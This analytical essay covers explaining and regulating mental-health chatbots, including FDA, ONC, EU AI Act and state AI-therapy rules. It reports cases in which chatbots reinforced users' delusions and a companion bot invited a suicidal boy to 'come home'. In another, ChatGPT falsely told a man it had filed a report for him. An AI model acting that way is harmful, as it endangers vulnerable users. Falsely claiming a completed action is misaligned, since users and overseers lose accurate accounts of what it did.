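The transcript doesn't show why the model replied as it did. It usually leaves out the vendor's hidden instructions, and it may leave out notes that the software stored from earlier conversations. Asking the chatbot afterwards only produces more generated text, not a record of what caused the reply. The vendor could learn more by running the same conversation repeatedly. If 150 of 200 runs produced an encouraging reply, that kind of reply was typical of the model in that situation, whereas 2 of 200 would suggest it was rare. The vendor could also remove earlier messages one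 at a time to see which ones affected the reply. Outsiders can't run these tests if the vendor has retired the model or won't release the hidden instructions.

Proving that the chatbot caused the illness is harder still. Suppose the 34-year-old woman in the invented case has another spell of high energy. She sleeps less, so she spends more of the night talking to the chatbot, and her ideas grow more ambitious. Her transcript would show long nights of conversation followed by increasingly grand claims, even if the chatbot had contributed nothing. It would look much the same if the conversations had kept her awake and brought on the spell.

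Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a reaction sometimes check whether the reaction returns when the patient takes the drug again. The second episode in Pierre's case resembles such a test, but the medication, the sleep and the chatbot had all changed at once. The case makes it plausible that the chatbot contributed, but it can't isolate the chatbot's effect from those of the other two changes.

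Medical records cover more patients than case reports but contain less detail about each. A Danish team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose notes suggested harm from chatbot use, most often worsening delusions. Clinicians rarely ask about chatbots, so the true number may be higher. On the other hand, patients have long had delusions about radios and televisions, so a note that a patient's delusions involve a chatbot may not mean that the chatbot caused or worsened them.

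Garcia and colleagues discuss a boy in Florida who died by suicide after a companion chatbot, playing a fictional character, urged him to come home. A check for false statements would have missed this invitation, which was neither true nor false and would have been harmless in many other conversations. Nobody can tell from the log what would have happened if the chatbot had replied differently, or whether the model's internal activity contained any sign of danger when it wrote the invitation. A developer with access to the weights could look for such a sign. The result would matter for repair, because a model that failed to detect the danger needs a different correction from one that detected it and stayed in character.

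### Reflective interpretability

Pendse and colleagues say that acute distress can make people quicker to accept new information as fact and to act on it, particularly when it seems to come from an authority. More explanation might then make a chatbot seem more authoritative without making its user more careful.

They propose what they call reflective interpretability, which has three parts. Users should be able to make sense of how a reply came about, know the limits of the support on offer, and have help in considering what a reply means for their own lives. This is much broader than interpretability research. Pendse and colleagues borrow four designs from mental health care:

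- *Role induction.* Therapists often begin by explaining what they can offer and where their role ends. A chatbot that noticed a conversation turning to mental health could do the same, describe how it produces replies, and ask what kind of support the user wants.
- *Advance directives.* Some patients write down, while well, how they would like others to treat them in a crisis. A chatbot user could describe the signs that they are becoming unwell and name people whom the chatbot should encourage them to contact.
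- *Intervention titration.* Psychiatrists adjust a drug and its dose in response to the patient's reports. A chatbot could regularly ask what is helping and show how another kind of therapy would have approached the same conversation.
- *Recourse.* Users could report a harmful conversation to a team that investigates what went wrong and tells them what it found.

For the woman in the invented case, the advance directive looks most useful. While well, she could write that sleeping three hours and feeling wonderful is a warning sign, and that the chatbot should then suggest calling her sister. She might dismiss the suggestion during a spell of high energy, but it would at least be her own. The directive would also give the model some of the personal context it lacks in the snowstorm example.

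Pendse and colleagues cite interviews in which users felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot suddenly refused to discuss a subject, and some found ways around the restriction. Role induction, here meaning an explanation beforehand of how chatbots work in general, might make refusals less hurtful, but users still wouldn't know why a chatbot refused a particular request.

Only recourse requires much knowledge of the model. Pendse and colleagues describe a man who believed that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions of saving the world. When he tried to report the conversation to OpenAI, ChatGPT gave him the false impression that it had filed a report for him. A human team could at least confirm that someone had read his complaint. To explain why the chatbot had encouraged him, the team would have to rerun the conversation and perhaps examine the model's internal activity, and even then it might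 not find the reason.

Displaying the model's reasoning also carries a risk. Pendse and colleagues give the example of a user who reads that the model's next step is to persuade them to change their beliefs. A therapist might plan the same thing privately, but a patient who reads it may feel manipulated, and a patient with paranoid beliefs may take it as proof of a plot. They therefore want designers to pace the information so that it doesn't overwhelm or coerce the user.

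That is reasonable advice about tone, but it conflicts with faithfulness. If the model generated a plan to change the user's beliefs and the vendor shows a gentler version, the user gets a more comfortable but less accurate explanation. A vendor could avoid some of the conflict by stating the aim at the start, for example, "I may question beliefs that seem to be frightening you." Users could then decide whether they wanted that kind of conversation.

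Pendse and colleagues present no trial evidence for any of the four designs. They propose measuring whether the designs increase people's sense of agency without making them less willing to use the service. People in distress turn to chatbots in large part because chatbots are easy to use, so a long set of questions at the start could drive some of them away.

### Certification in four phases

Garcia and colleagues conclude that the atypicality problem can be reduced but not eliminated, so they propose a way to manage it. Under dynamic contextual certification, a chatbot would receive approval for a particular use with a particular group of patients under particular supervision. Approval would proceed in four phases:

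1. A small pilot in a low-risk setting, such as support for patients with mild depression or anxiety under close clinical supervision. Staff keep records of the conversations and look for replies that patients misread.
2. Trials in neighbouring groups, for example moving from patients with chronic depression to patients who also have anxiety. Success with mild anxiety would not permit use in psychosis.
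3. Wider use, including direct sale to the public, but only for the uses and groups that earlier trials have covered.
4. Continuous monitoring. A major update to the model or a newly discovered risk leads to fresh evaluation, and approval can be withdrawn.

The first two phases resemble drug trials and, like them, can easily miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000. The probability that a pilot with 200 patients includes no such case is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Most rare harms would be discovered only in wider use, which makes the fourth phase at least as important as the first.

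The amount of testing could also grow quickly. Ten diagnoses, three age groups and three levels of supervision make 90 combinations, and a vendor that updated its model twice a year might have to retest many of them each time. A regulator would probably have to group similar combinations and accept some risk that those in the same group differ in unexpected ways.

Garcia and colleagues want conversation records to serve the purpose that flight recorders serve in aviation. But when they describe the third phase, they acknowledge that the limited interpretability of neural networks makes it unclear how to evaluate and correct a model after a failure, and they leave this as an open research question.

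Investigators can use a flight recorder because engineers know what an aircraft's parts do, so a record of falling oil pressure points to something they can inspect and replace. A chat log records only the input and output and doesn't identify a part of the model to repair, which is a serious gap. The vendor can add an instruction or train the model on better replies, then repeat the conversation and see that the harmful reply has gone. This doesn't show whether the vendor has corrected the general fault or only its appearance in that conversation. Withdrawing approval is the only remedy in the scheme that doesn't depend on knowing this.

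Some people will object that such caution keeps help from people who need it, since parts of the rural United States have more than 30,000 patients for each psychiatrist. Garcia and colleagues answer that about 23% of Americans had a mental illness in 2022, so even a small share of them is a large number of people. But the scheme would not reach people who already discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot, which did not go through such a pilot.

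### The US test for clinical decision support

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the law in its guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and replaced with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. To be excluded, software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support or give recommendations to a health professional. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

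A tool that fails the test is still legal to sell, but it counts as a device, and the FDA may require evidence that it is safe and effective. The guidance is not binding, so developers may satisfy the law in other ways, but it is the best indication of what the agency will accept.

| What the FDA recommends disclosing | What this might mean for the woman's psychiatrist |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | The tool is for psychiatrists treating adults with depression, and not for emergencies |
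| The medical information that the software uses | The case description, plus anything the software took from her record |
| How the developer built and tested the method | The type of model, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing ones | The two spells may count as hypomania, but the record has no family history |

Nothing in the table requires anyone to describe the model's internal computation. The FDA wants a plain-language explanation of the basis for the advice, even if the software is complex or its design is a trade secret.

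One of the FDA's examples is a program that ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies for results that fit the patient's diagnosis and demographic details. The FDA classes it as a device because it doesn't give the clinician the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or point out warnings from the drugs' labels. A similar program for cancer drugs does all three, and the FDA doesn't class it as a device.

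On this evidence, a language model that cited its sources well would come close to passing. But the cancer program computes its ranking from the studies, so a doctor who reads them sees what produced the result. A language model can cite a relevant guideline for advice that it reached in some other way. The psychiatrist could then review a good basis for choosing quetiapine that was not the basis for the model's recommendation. The guidance does not discuss this possibility.

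Another FDA example sets a stricter standard. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the doctor isn't told "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Citations alone would not supply that information. A language model's stated reasons might omit some of the variables, so changing details of the case and checking whether the recommendation changes would give better evidence. The guidance doesn't specify how to verify the list of variables.

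Two other requirements could be harder for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends describing the data behind the software so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their own patients. A vendor that builds its tool on another company's model may not know what was in the training text. The software must also offer options rather than a directive. The FDA allows a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but several drugs might suit the woman. A tool that named only quetiapine might therefore count as a device, no matter how well it cited the research.

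The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions fails the test, because clinicians would have too little time to review the advice and automation bias would increase. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical. Presumably an alert that a patient may attempt suicide tonight would count as time-critical, but a choice of long-term medication would not.

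This exclusion doesn't cover software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers. Under the guidance, such software meets the definition of a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products. Covington criticizes the agency for offering so little on consumer tools and AI. The law defines a device by its intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the definition even if many people ask it about their medication.

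### Disclosure in US health records

Another US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. A final rule from ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria for decision support and required developers to supply "source attributes", often called a model card. These are facts about the tool, not references for its advice. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* explains that they were meant to show health care organizations how developers had built, trained and validated an AI tool.

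The duty applied to tools that developers supplied as part of certified record software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A hospital that bought a psychiatric tool separately might not have received a model card.

This rule required the kind of information about training data that many clinicians had asked for in Schopp and colleagues' interviews, but not knowledge of the model's workings. Citing sources would not have satisfied it, because a reference to a treatment guideline doesn't show what data the developer used.

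The government is now abolishing the requirement. It proposed the change in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association wanted to keep the decision support criteria unchanged. ONC published the final rule in October 2026, dropping many of the other deregulatory proposals but keeping this one. The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that the rule removes every source-attribute requirement for decision support and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026.

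The government's reason has some force, since few doctors are likely to open a model card during a consultation. But hospital staff who choose the software could use the card before any doctor sees the tool, and about two years without proof that model cards helped is weak evidence that they were useless. Without a card, a hospital is less likely to notice that a developer tested a tool only on patients very different from the hospital's.

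Developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and laws against discrimination, as The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) points out. A large hospital can make a model card a condition of purchase, but a psychiatrist in a small practice has much less bargaining power.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess, and software for treatment decisions usually needs this assessment. The duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses.

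Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organization using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any technical means of explaining its output. Citations would help a psychiatrist use the advice appropriately, but they could not replace the information about accuracy and risks. The words "where applicable" make it doubtful that a developer must invent a way to explain a model's output if none exists.

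Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. A hospital could meet much of this through training, test results and a clear right to overrule the system. But if the system responded to a patient's race in ways no one had discovered, its overseers would not understand its limits very well. Article 14 therefore gives developers a reason to test the system on altered cases, and perhaps to examine its internal activity where those tests leave doubts.

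Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organization that made the decision must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A clinic could answer that the tool suggested quetiapine, and that the psychiatrist considered the suggestion alongside the patient's history, in which two spells of high energy were decisive. It would not have to describe the model's computation.

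The right also covers only the separate list of high-risk uses, which includes the triage of emergency patients but not treatment advice in general. The woman probably could not invoke it over her prescription, but a patient whom a program had ranked low for urgent care might be able to.

European data protection law may require a more faithful explanation, though usually only when no human takes a real part in the decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court said that a complicated formula would not be enough, and suggested that a company might explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

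A researcher who deletes the two spells and reruns the case produces that kind of explanation. If courts took the same approach to medical advice, they would accept a plausible written explanation only if it matched how the system behaved. The vendor would have to test the system, but would not need to find features or circuits inside the model.

The AI Act also contains a simpler duty, in force since August 2026, to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. This might correct the belief that a person is writing, but it would do little for a user who knows the chatbot is a machine and has come to believe it is conscious.

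### State limits on AI therapy

Some US states regulate who may provide therapy but pay little attention to how a model works. An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative tasks and some supporting work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients as a therapist. AI may draft recommendations or treatment plans only if the professional reviews and approves them. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

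Nevada passed a law the same year that bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide professional mental health care. Utah requires mental health chatbots to identify themselves as AI, and New York requires companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. Pendse and colleagues mention rules that require such a reminder every three hours, and suggest that research on how distressed people interpret chatbots could improve these rules.

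An AI therapist prohibited in Illinois would remain illegal even if it came with citations and a complete account of the model's computation. Citations would help the professional review draft treatment plans, as the law requires, but the law does not specify how thorough the review must be. A therapist who approved every draft after a quick glance would raise the concern about over-reliance that the FDA's test is meant to address.

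These laws clearly apply to companies that sell an "AI therapist," but they may not cover general-purpose chatbots that nobody advertises as therapy. Many of the people in the published cases used general-purpose chatbots.

The Illinois law also bars therapists from letting AI detect clients' emotions or mental states. If researchers built a reliable probe that detected signs of hypomania in a model's internal activity as it processed a client's messages, an Illinois therapist who used it might break the law, even if it gave earlier warning than any questionnaire. Legislators had reason to be cautious because probes trained on one kind of text can fail on another, but the ban has no exception for a method that passes a proper trial.
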